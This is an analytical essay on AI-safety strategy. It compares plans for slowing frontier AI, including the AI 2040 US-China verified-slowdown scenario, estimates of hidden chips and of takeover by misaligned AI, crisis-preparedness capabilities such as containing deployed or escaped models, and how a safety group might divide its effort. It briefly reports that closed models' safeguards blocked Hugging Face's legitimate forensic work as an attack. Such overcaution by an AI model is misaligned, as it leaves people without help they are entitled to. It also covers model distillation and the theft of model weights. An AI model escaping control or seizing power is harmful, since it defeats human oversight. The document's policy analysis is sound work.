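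Where the table shows that a document leaves something out, the company may have a plan for it that it has not published.

| Plan | Scaling | Regulation | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030, without sudden jumps | Wants common standards but concentrates on technical work | Leaves out structural risks, which would include an arms race |
| Anthropic's *Core Views*, 2023 | Rapid progress will probably continue | In the pessimistic case, institutions must act on a warning | Warns that races could lead countries to use unsafe AI |
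| Bowman's *Checklist*, 2024 | AI that can do any remote job will probably arrive this decade | Little change at first, then heavy government involvement | Expects states to try to steal models |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Progress is gradual and each system teaches lessons for the next | Adapts to new laws, but does not say who would enforce its proposed limits | Wants international standards |
| Amodei's pacing essays, 2026 | AI is already speeding up its own development | Needs a federal law, with thresholds that an agency would set | Needs a US lead large enough to allow a slowdown |

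## Independent groups' plans for different levels of political will

Most of Amodei's plan needs governments to act, and neither developers nor independent safety groups can make them. But independent groups have no product to protect, so they can propose measures that would require large sacrifices from developers. Which measures are feasible depends on political will, meaning how much governments or company leaders will sacrifice to reduce AI risk. Nobody knows how much political will there will be, so some groups have written a separate plan for each level.

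### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

The nonprofit Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by the political will they need and the time they would gain for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
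| A | Major powers, under a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |

Under Plan A, countries invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly. Under Plan C, the company has so little time that it hurries to hand work over to AI systems, even if the handover is "janky". Greenblatt also has a Plan E, for situations with even less political will than under Plan D.

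A three-year research project suits Plan A, barely fits the longest version of Plan B, and would finish far too late for Plan C. Epoch's index showed a lead of under two months in September. A developer with that lead could not carry out even Plan C unless it persuaded competitors to slow down too.

### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with five others, and the AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026. It tells a year-by-year story in which the US government does what the authors recommend and other countries follow their own interests. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says the aim is for superintelligence to develop over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

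*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide written with help from AI, describes the story in detail. In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal and China accepts.

The first measures are crude but easy to check. Big owners of AI chips and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, but companies can keep running existing models. Meanwhile, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and fit each other's data centres with devices that detect new training. Alexander (2026), who wrote parts of the scenario, adds in *Introducing Plan A* that all chips then go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

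Research resumes in 2030. Private companies train new models in the monitored data centres, keeping them below a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. The companies must publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that rivals can catch up and outsiders can spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. Customers' use of the models stays private.

In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the two countries stop raising the limit. Vast numbers of these expert AIs then work on alignment in secure data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Regulators start loosening the limit in 2040, ten years after superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote much of the scenario, says the pause could continue indefinitely if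 alignment remained unsolved.

Under Kokotajlo's proposed deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy or seize them. This is meant to keep the race from restarting with far more computing power if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo also suggests switches that would let each country disable the other's new chips.

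### The chips nobody can find

Alexander reports that the team estimates the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. In the scenario itself, though, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

In the scenario, 0.001% of the world's computing power equals about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the remaining 1.5% would equal about 4.2 million. A government could use these to train a dangerous military AI in secret. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then.

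The hidden share would also shrink if monitored computing power kept growing. By 2034 the scenario has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s worldwide, and a hidden 4.2 million would be 0.007% of that. Letting countries build more data centres therefore makes cheating less rewarding, unless the hidden project discovers a much more efficient way to train AI.

Alexander gives two more reasons to hurry. Arms-control agreements often collapse for political reasons, and chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university department's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, inspectors will no longer be able to find every project.

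### The fallback plans and their odds

*AI 2040* also describes what happens if the United States makes a different choice in 2029. It labels its plans slightly differently from Greenblatt. His Plan B covers any lead that the US government secures for safety work, whereas Plan B in *AI 2040* means sabotaging China.

| Plan | What happens | From automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
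|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI and spends its longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
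| S | Governments halt frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Hamamoto takes these figures from a supplement by Eli Lifland, a co-author. The times and the chances of avoiding takeover are Lifland's medians for plans that begin in early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. He gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 10% for Plan D.

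In Plan B, the president merges the main American AI projects into one. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between trusting the AIs and escalating towards war. In Plan C, the leading company pauses briefly, then resumes as competitors catch up.

Plan S is a shutdown. Existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms and make sure most chips are not running large training jobs. AI still improves through secret projects, at a tenth of its earlier speed or less. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A. They still recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade, and safety researchers would learn less in that time without stronger models to study.

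Kokotajlo's estimate of the odds of Plan A has moved a little. In an 80,000 Hours interview in late July, he gave 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", which is a broader target. A week later, Lawfare introduced him by saying he had already changed his estimate. He said he was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the government to be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less agreed. His estimate presumably rose, but the deal remains unlikely on any of these figures.

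### Would the two governments agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Under Plan A, Chinese companies get access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead protected a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back.

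The scenario supports this objection. In Plan B and Plan C, the United States refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and in Plan C this ruins a possible deal. Plan A needs the same inspectors. The authors are writing a recommendation, so they can assume that the president accepts the inspectors, but anyone who wants to carry out the plan has to find out what would change the president's mind.

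*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who once worked for the British government, gives a better answer on China. It argues that China is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. But it doesn't answer Krier's question about what would happen to Taiwan. The deal would almost certainly have to cover Taiwan, since it depends on controlling the supply of chips and Taiwan makes most of them.

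A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement raised the more basic problem that most politicians treat AI and relations with China as separate issues, so they would have to accept much of the safety community's outlook before they would even think of a deal. The US-China talks have partly resolved this problem, but they have not covered the speed of development.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks strict American rules would be easier to pass first and would make a deal more likely. They would also slow China, since its companies learn from American models.

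### Progress outside the monitored data centres

Under Plan A, governments watch chips much more closely than ideas. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, whereas Plan A would spread it by requiring all research to be published.

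The project replied that its regulators would also slow work on algorithms, and that companies would invest less in new methods if they had to share them. Secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden advances that work with far less computing power have been rare. The reply's author would worry more if Plan A gave people many more resources for finding one, which it might do for a hidden project that could freely read everyone else's research.

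The plan therefore relies on good regulators. According to one reader, the co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress. A critic on LessWrong imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. The American regulator's 200 staff are busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish, and by the time world leaders discuss the method, everyone has copied it. The critic doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half. An overloaded regulator is plausible, since only 36 people evaluate models for the EU.

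The same critic proposed destroying chip factories and chipmaking equipment, because governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair a broken deal. One author thought the proposal could be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips could be decisive if the world had dismantled its chip industry, though it would matter little in a world full of data centres. The critic replied that chips tend to fail after about five years and that spies would probably discover the project.

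### Nationalisation and the power of the state

The reader who doubted the politics also expected the US government to take over the AI companies. A takeover would be about the simplest promise for candidates competing to sound tough, and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, might provide the legal power. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

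Krier thinks Plan A already amounts to nationalisation in practice. The authors reject this because private companies would still build the models and work out how to align them, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. That describes what the authors want, but it doesn't show that a president would go no further. In their own Plan B, the president ends up in control of a merged national project.

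Krier's more serious worry is that a system for monitoring data centres and shutting them down could become a tool of repression. The authors answer that a president can already seize control of a company or block its sales, and that monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. They also want more companies and countries at the frontier of AI.

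This addresses secrecy well, since a company would find it hard to hide a loyalty to its chief executive in a model whose training everyone can examine. It is less convincing about force, because people who can see an abuse still need someone able to stop it, and the scenario's supplements say only that courts "might" help as a backstop.

The economic forecasts have also drawn criticism. In the scenario, output grows by about 50% in 2032, most people lose their jobs, and permit fees for chips and robots fund a dividend for every American adult. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth close to "science fantasy". The authors admit their numbers are uncertain. Slower growth would leave less money to win over people who had lost their jobs, though it would not make the chips harder to track.

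### A company's plan and a worldwide halt

Other groups plan for very different amounts of political will. Redwood Research uses a fictional company called Magma to describe what a responsible developer should do. Magma keeps up with its rivals and prepares its safety work until AI clearly speeds up AI research. It then tries to hand that safety work to AI systems it can trust, or to help bring about a coordinated pause.

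Greenblatt and Larsen have written what they call a "very rough draft" of a similar plan for a company in a Plan C world. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes that the plan includes advice on how to change course if events differ from what they expect. Such a plan needs only one willing company, but it leaves that company's leaders to judge whether their AI is safe while rivals catch up.

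*AI 2040* contains sharply different estimates of whether that could work. For the short slowdown in Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Under Plan A, the estimates range from 19% to 30%. The estimates for the two plans rest on different assumptions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Greenblatt thinks an international deal would add little protection against takeover, while Kokotajlo thinks it would add a lot. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view has good reason to spend time advising companies.

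MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, has given up on plans that rely on developers. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under existing conditions. He was appalled that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy, then public communication, then technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

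*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the kind of halt MIRI wants. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and check how their owners use them. People could keep using today's AI. These terms resemble the first year of Plan A, but the agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations easier to hide. The halt would last until AI development could proceed safely, with no set end date.

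The choice between a managed slowdown and a halt depends mainly on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is. Suppose an 11-year slowdown gives researchers a 70% chance of solving alignment and a 30-year halt gives them 90%, but everything is lost if either deal collapses early.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Slowdown of 11 years succeeds | Halt of 30 years succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 19% |
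| 1% | 63% | 67% |

The slowdown is much better than the halt if deals are fragile, but slightly worse if they are durable. The 90% figure also needs a reason, because waiting solves nothing by itself. On LessWrong, supporters of a halt suggested that the world might become more peaceful, as France and Germany have since 1926, or that people might find ways to raise human intelligence. One author doubted that such methods could change a whole population within 30 years.

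### Preparing for political will that may never come

Alexander draws on the economist Milton Friedman to argue that Plan A is worth a safety group's time even if it has at most a 15% or 20% chance of happening. Friedman thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. A LessWrong reader went further and wanted the field to put most of its effort into the unlikely futures in which political will suddenly appears, because the reader saw little hope in the others.

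Sceptics reply that a plan can't create the political will it needs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of *AI 2040* was too strange to persuade politicians. Another reader argued that the bottleneck is political will rather than research, so the first task is to get people to agree that there is a problem.

Lifland estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points, while moving to Plan C raises it by 15. Work that makes Plan A one point more likely is therefore worth about as much as work that makes Plan C three points more likely. On Greenblatt's figures, a one-point increase in the likelihood of either plan is worth about the same, so a group that agrees with him should usually work on whichever plan is easier to bring about.

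Planning for a crisis that never comes wastes fairly little effort. *AI 2040* took most of the team's time for a year, which is a lot for one nonprofit but tiny for the field. A crisis may also call for only part of a plan. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems a week after *AI 2040* came out, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. He asked for more transparency and for companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

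In August the team had already published tentative rules for the United States alone. One would let companies automate their research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier; Anthropic's current wait is 14 days. These proposals are less polished than Plan A, but they need only one government's consent. The team could write them within weeks because it had spent a year on Plan A.

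There may also be political will for a plan other than the one a group has prepared. A commenter in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* thought that momentum was building for a shutdown and asked why the authors did not use it. A group that had planned only for a managed slowdown might have to oppose a popular ban or support one that nobody had designed. It makes sense to prepare at least a short plan for both a slowdown and a ban, especially since each begins with locating chips and stopping new training.

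Timing is a more urgent problem. The deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If it does, a president who follows the scenario's timetable will be negotiating after the dangerous acceleration has begun. Alexander says the monitoring devices need another one to two years of work. Until they are ready, the two governments would have to keep all new training stopped, because they could not check whether companies that resumed it were staying below the limit. That would make the deal much harder for either side to accept.

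## Which actions hold up when the assumptions fail

Nobody knows whether the United States and China will negotiate a deal like the one in *AI 2040*, or whether they would start in time. A safety group still has to decide what to do this year, so it needs to know which actions would be worth taking even if the larger plan failed.

### Eight actions and three failures

The table below shows how well eight common actions hold up if each main assumption fails. Scaling has two columns because it can stall or jump. "Holds" means the action keeps most of its value, "weakens" means it loses a good part, and "fails" means it achieves little until conditions improve. E marks entries based mainly on something that has already happened, and J marks judgements.

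| Action | Scaling stalls | Scaling jumps | Regulation retreats | Great-power conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Holds: existing models still need testing (J) | Weakens: tests become too easy (E) | Weakens: access depends on developers (E) | Weakens: military models are secret (J) |
| Security of model weights | Weakens: open models catch up (J) | Holds: a stolen model is more dangerous (J) | Holds: developers guard their secrets anyway (E) | Holds: more states try to steal models (J) |
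| Incident response | Holds: existing models can do damage (E) | Holds, if ready beforehand (J) | Weakens: nobody can make a company help (J) | Weakens: an accident looks like an attack (J) |
| Alignment research | Holds: more time, though less money (J) | Weakens: long projects finish late (J) | Holds: it needs no law (E) | Weakens: staff move to military work (J) |
| Verification technology | Holds: engineers have time to finish (J) | Weakens: devices arrive late (J) | Weakens: no government installs it (J) | Fails until talks resume (J) |
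| Legislation | Weakens: urgency fades (E) | Weakens: laws take effect late (E) | Fails, though drafts survive (E) | Weakens: military work gets exemptions (J) |
| Backing a careful developer | Weakens: rivals catch up (J) | Weakens: its lead is under two months (E) | Weakens: rivals face no limits (E) | Weakens: its government may overrule it (E) |
| A pause | Weakens: there is less to stop (J) | Weakens: agreement takes too long (J) | Weakens: companies stop only for weeks (E) | Fails: neither side trusts the other (J) |

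Only 12 of the 32 entries rest on evidence, and some of that evidence is thin. For example, the claim that urgency fades if scaling stalls comes from one commentator's account of Washington after GPT-5. The last column is almost all judgement, because no great powers have yet fought a war over AI. The one entry there with evidence relies on the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which is only indirect evidence about a war with China.

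No action holds up in every column of the table. Securing model weights comes closest, while legislation, backing a developer and a pause hold up in none. Those three may still be good choices, because the table shows what share of its value an action keeps, not how much value it started with. For example, a good law that loses half its value may prevent more harm than a perfect emergency drill.

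A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its report. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

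Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, a rival could still copy the model through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that new defences cut the success rate of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning from 54% to 0.2% in an internal test. But a rival can also learn from the model's answers, which customers still have to see.

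Freely downloadable models further limit the value of weight security, but they can also help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts how Hugging Face investigated the July attack. The safeguards on advanced closed models blocked its forensic work as an attempted attack, so its staff used open-weight models instead. Groups that prepare for incidents should therefore arrange in advance for responders to have models that will help them. Groups that campaign to restrict open models should check what responders would use instead.

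A pause depends more than the other actions on every developer taking part. Leading developers endorsed a slowdown in September, but Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition and the desire for profit stood in the way. If a pause bound every developer except one with a sixteenth of the leaders' effective computing power, and that developer's power grew fourfold a year, it would catch up in two years.

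### A pilot study of what governments need

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) is a pilot study and the best attempt so far to compare actions across many AI crises. It examines what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, rather than which crisis is most likely. Defence and emergency planners already work this way.

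The study covers four classes of threat. For each class, the team chose three axes with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor has or lacks authority | AI acts alone or needs a person's approval |
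| AI and biology | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor has or lacks authority | Few or many hold the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | Few or many hold the capability | AI acts alone or needs a person's approval |

Three axes give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The paper reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so the team apparently left a few combinations empty. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe.

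The team listed 65 capabilities, each combining a function with a target, such as cutting off access to a model that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates: does the crisis create a need for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

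Five decision rules turn these ratings into priorities. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability qualifies.

| Rule | A capability qualifies if |
|---|---|
| No regret | The crisis creates a need for it, it helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
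| No substitute | It helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | It meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

Institutional mobilisation (getting the right parts of government to act) and joint international action ranked at or near the top under most rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before its officials agree on probabilities or how much risk to accept.

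The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which institutional mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios (probably a single one), compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely resolves them.

Containment also stood out when Mengesha and colleagues compared the capabilities needed in existential scenarios with those needed in lesser global catastrophes. Only four capabilities were unique to the existential scenarios: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for the worst case may therefore require only a short list of additional measures.

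A government could not improvise most of its response to a loss-of-control crisis. The gap between what a crisis required and what officials could put together in time was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be 28%.

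These results are preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two of its members rated each one. Seven existential scenarios are too few for a firm ranking, and choosing the most severe scenario for each combination probably favoured containment. Only 14% of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, the British government's scenario in which AI progress slows, so the pilot offers little guidance if progress stalls.

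The choice of scenarios can also skew the results, as Mengesha and colleagues accept. American emergency planners once based their list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them related to terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism.

Two of the recommendations take so little effort that they are worth following even if the assumptions fail. A government can name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and it can check which developers, cloud companies and allies its officials already know well enough to call.

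### Policies that depend on timelines

In RAND's review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that are useful only on some. The first group includes technical experts in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. Because these policies build institutions and don't depend on one kind of AI, they should remain useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a new technology.

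The second group includes strict safety requirements that start soon, which assume short timelines, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes long ones. Officials who choose such policies should state their assumptions and reconsider as evidence comes in. Even waiting for evidence requires early preparation, since a government may need years to set up retraining and unemployment schemes.

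The RAND team would also fund AI research, talent and computing infrastructure steadily, whatever the timeline, which fits its aim of keeping the United States ahead. This is a less obvious choice for a safety group, because more computing infrastructure can speed up the scaling the group is trying to prepare for.

This sorting is based on the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. The harm from acting late would also be easier to see and to blame on someone, so officials may give it too much weight. Sarma and colleagues respond by prioritizing actions that are useful either way.

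Some policies are worthwhile only under certain assumptions. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit to build now, and not having it would cost 20 units if a danger arrived before the next review. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of the danger arriving by then is above 5%. If hidden costs bring the cost of building it now to 4 units, the chance has to be above 20%. People who agree about timelines can therefore still disagree about whether to build the safeguard, and they would do better to argue about its costs.

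Actions described as useful "on any timeline" may still come too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the institutions they recommend will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

### Three governance strategies

The difficulty of alignment matters as much as timing. One comparison of governance strategies varies both, with alignment ranging from easy, where today's techniques are enough, to impossible, and timelines ranging from about three years to more than 30.

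| Strategy | What it involves | When it looks best |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Several developers work under regulation and build defences before dangerous AI spreads | Alignment is fairly easy, or timelines are long |
| Strategic advantage | One country or a small alliance builds advanced AI first, under close government control | Timelines are fairly short, alignment is moderately hard and cooperation looks unlikely |
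| Global moratorium | Countries jointly limit training until they can develop AI safely | Alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, or timelines are extremely short |

Cooperation needs time for defences to spread, so it works badly if powerful AI is only a year or two away. Winning a race to build powerful AI is pointless if nobody can align it. If powerful AI is several decades away, cooperation looks best even if alignment is very hard, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI in that time.

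The comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. That is a large assumption, since the comparison itself ranks cooperation as the easiest to bring about and a moratorium as the hardest. Attempting a strategy can also do harm. A moratorium that slows only the most careful developers may be worse than none, and a country that starts racing too early may provoke rivals without gaining a useful lead.

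When the evidence is unclear, the comparison leans towards cooperation, because governments can switch from cooperation to either of the other two strategies more easily than they can switch back. This is a reasonable default, but it could fail on short timelines, when there may be no time to switch. A group that can't settle on one strategy would do better to choose work that all three need. Each requires a way to tell how hard alignment is, and each becomes harder if someone steals the most capable models.

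### Safe actions may be too weak

An action can help a little in every scenario without preventing a catastrophe in any. The pilot's results support this worry, since coordination came first in most rankings but was almost never decisive. A group that always chose the safest option could, for example, spend a decade training officials who had no power to shut anything down.

One reply is that small improvements matter if the outcome is close. Some strategists think the first human-level systems may be fairly easy to align, in which case slightly better tests or security could be enough to avoid disaster. They prefer a "playbook" of helpful measures to a single grand plan. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain without drastic action, such as a halt to AI development, will find this unconvincing.

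A better reply is to choose actions that are useful in every scenario, then add the few preparations that only the worst case needs. If the pilot is right, those preparations are mainly legal powers, contacts and technical methods for cutting off models and computing power. A government can prepare these without using them, but such powers can be abused, so they need limits before a crisis begins.

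### Advocacy that speeds AI up

Other actions may do the opposite of what their supporters intend. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warned about superintelligence persuaded entrepreneurs to build it. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by MIRI's predecessor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference months before they helped found OpenAI. A foundation worried about AI risk later directed $30 million to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing concerns about alignment.

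He expects the same mistake with governments. He predicts that officials who come to believe AI will decide the future will develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. He also doubts that delay helps, because American institutions may be less competent in ten years than they are now.

Landau-Taylor's history is good evidence that safety advocates helped start leading AI companies, but weaker evidence about how much they sped up AI, because he does not estimate when others would have built similar systems. His prediction about government has a mixed record. The Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, but the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict a release and told developers to hire auditors. His claim that nobody has good reason to expect superintelligence soon is harder to defend now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code.

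Actions also differ in their risk of backfiring. Backing a developer carries the most risk, because even a careful company adds a competitor to the race. One supporter of this approach, who has a family stake in Anthropic, accepts that AI companies can do almost unlimited harm and that outsiders have no reliable way to judge their leaders. He still thinks a lead of several months could allow a great deal of automated safety research. A plan for handling escaped models carries less risk, because it gives nobody much reason to build bigger ones.

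Before acting, a group can ask who else would use the result and how. A public demonstration of a dangerous ability might frighten legislators, but it might also convince a general that his country needs to get that ability first. The group could show the demonstration privately to the officials who can fix the weakness it exposes, and publish afterwards.

Landau-Taylor's alternative is to make institutions more competent, for example by employing officials who understand what they regulate. This matches the pilot's highest-ranked capability, although he is much more doubtful about the danger. But some of his reforms, such as ridding universities of fraud, would take far longer than many forecasts allow.

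### A field that hedges alike

If every group follows the same sensible advice, they may all end up with the same portfolio. Suppose there are five approaches to safety, only one of which will work, and each needs a team of at least 50 people. Five groups have 50 people each. If every group divides its staff equally among the five approaches, each approach gets 50 people in total, but in five separate teams of ten, so none succeeds. If each group takes a different approach, one of them will succeed.

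Diversification therefore matters more for the field than for any one group. Funders can best provide it because they see several groups' plans, but a field with one dominant funder may overlook whatever that funder overlooks. Groups can help by telling one another which approaches they have chosen and which assumptions those depend on.

There are two arguments against full specialisation. Some work benefits from repetition, such as having a second team check whether a model is safe. A group with a single project may also collapse if that project fails, and the field would then lose experienced staff. Most groups can avoid such a collapse by keeping some broadly useful work alongside their speciality.

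### How one group could divide its effort

Suppose a 20-person group tests models, which is useful in most futures. It could also hedge against a retreat in regulation and a break in US-China talks, and make one large bet on verification technology. The values below are invented.

| Use of staff | People | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models, first five people at 4 points each | 5 | 20 |
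| Testing models, next five people at 2 points each | 5 | 10 |
| Two hedges, each with a 15% chance of saving 40 points | 4 | 12 |
| One bet, with a 10% chance of gaining 300 points | 6 | 30 |

This gives half the staff to work that is useful everywhere, a fifth to hedges and just under a third to the bet, for a total of 72 points. Each additional person testing models would add only 1 point, so the group would expect 48 points if it dropped the bet and moved its six people to testing. The bet fails nine times in ten, which leaves the group with 42 points, only six fewer than if it had moved those people to testing.

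The bet is worth making if its chance of success is above 2%, because at 2% it would only add the same six points. A member who estimates the chance at 4% and one who estimates it at 15% can therefore agree to make it. But a bet has to be large enough to work. If the verification device needs six engineers, assigning three achieves nothing.

The group also has to consider what others are doing. If another organisation already has a team working on the same device, and a second team would raise the chance of success only from 10% to 12%, the bet again adds just six points, and the group should look for one that nobody else has made. It should also reject any bet that could cause serious harm if it went wrong, because the only downside included in this calculation is wasted effort.

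A review every three months seems frequent enough for AI, with an earlier one if an assumption behind a hedge fails, another group takes up the same bet, the bet misses a milestone set in advance, or funding falls sharply. If the US-China talks broke down, for example, the people working on that hedge would carry out their plan, and the group would ask whether anyone would still install its verification device.

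Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. When a threshold is reached, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. The warning is fair for national policy, but a small group can more easily commit itself in advance. It can make small, reversible steps automatic, such as freezing hiring or calling an ally, and have triggers for larger steps start a review with a deadline of a week or two.

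Even a group that reviews its plans often should not reassign people often. If people lose three months of work each time they move to a new project, and the group moves them every six months, they lose half their time. Before moving anyone, the group should expect the new division of people among projects to remain better for long enough to make up for the lost work. The main exception is a project that has clearly failed, because keeping its team together only wastes more of their time.
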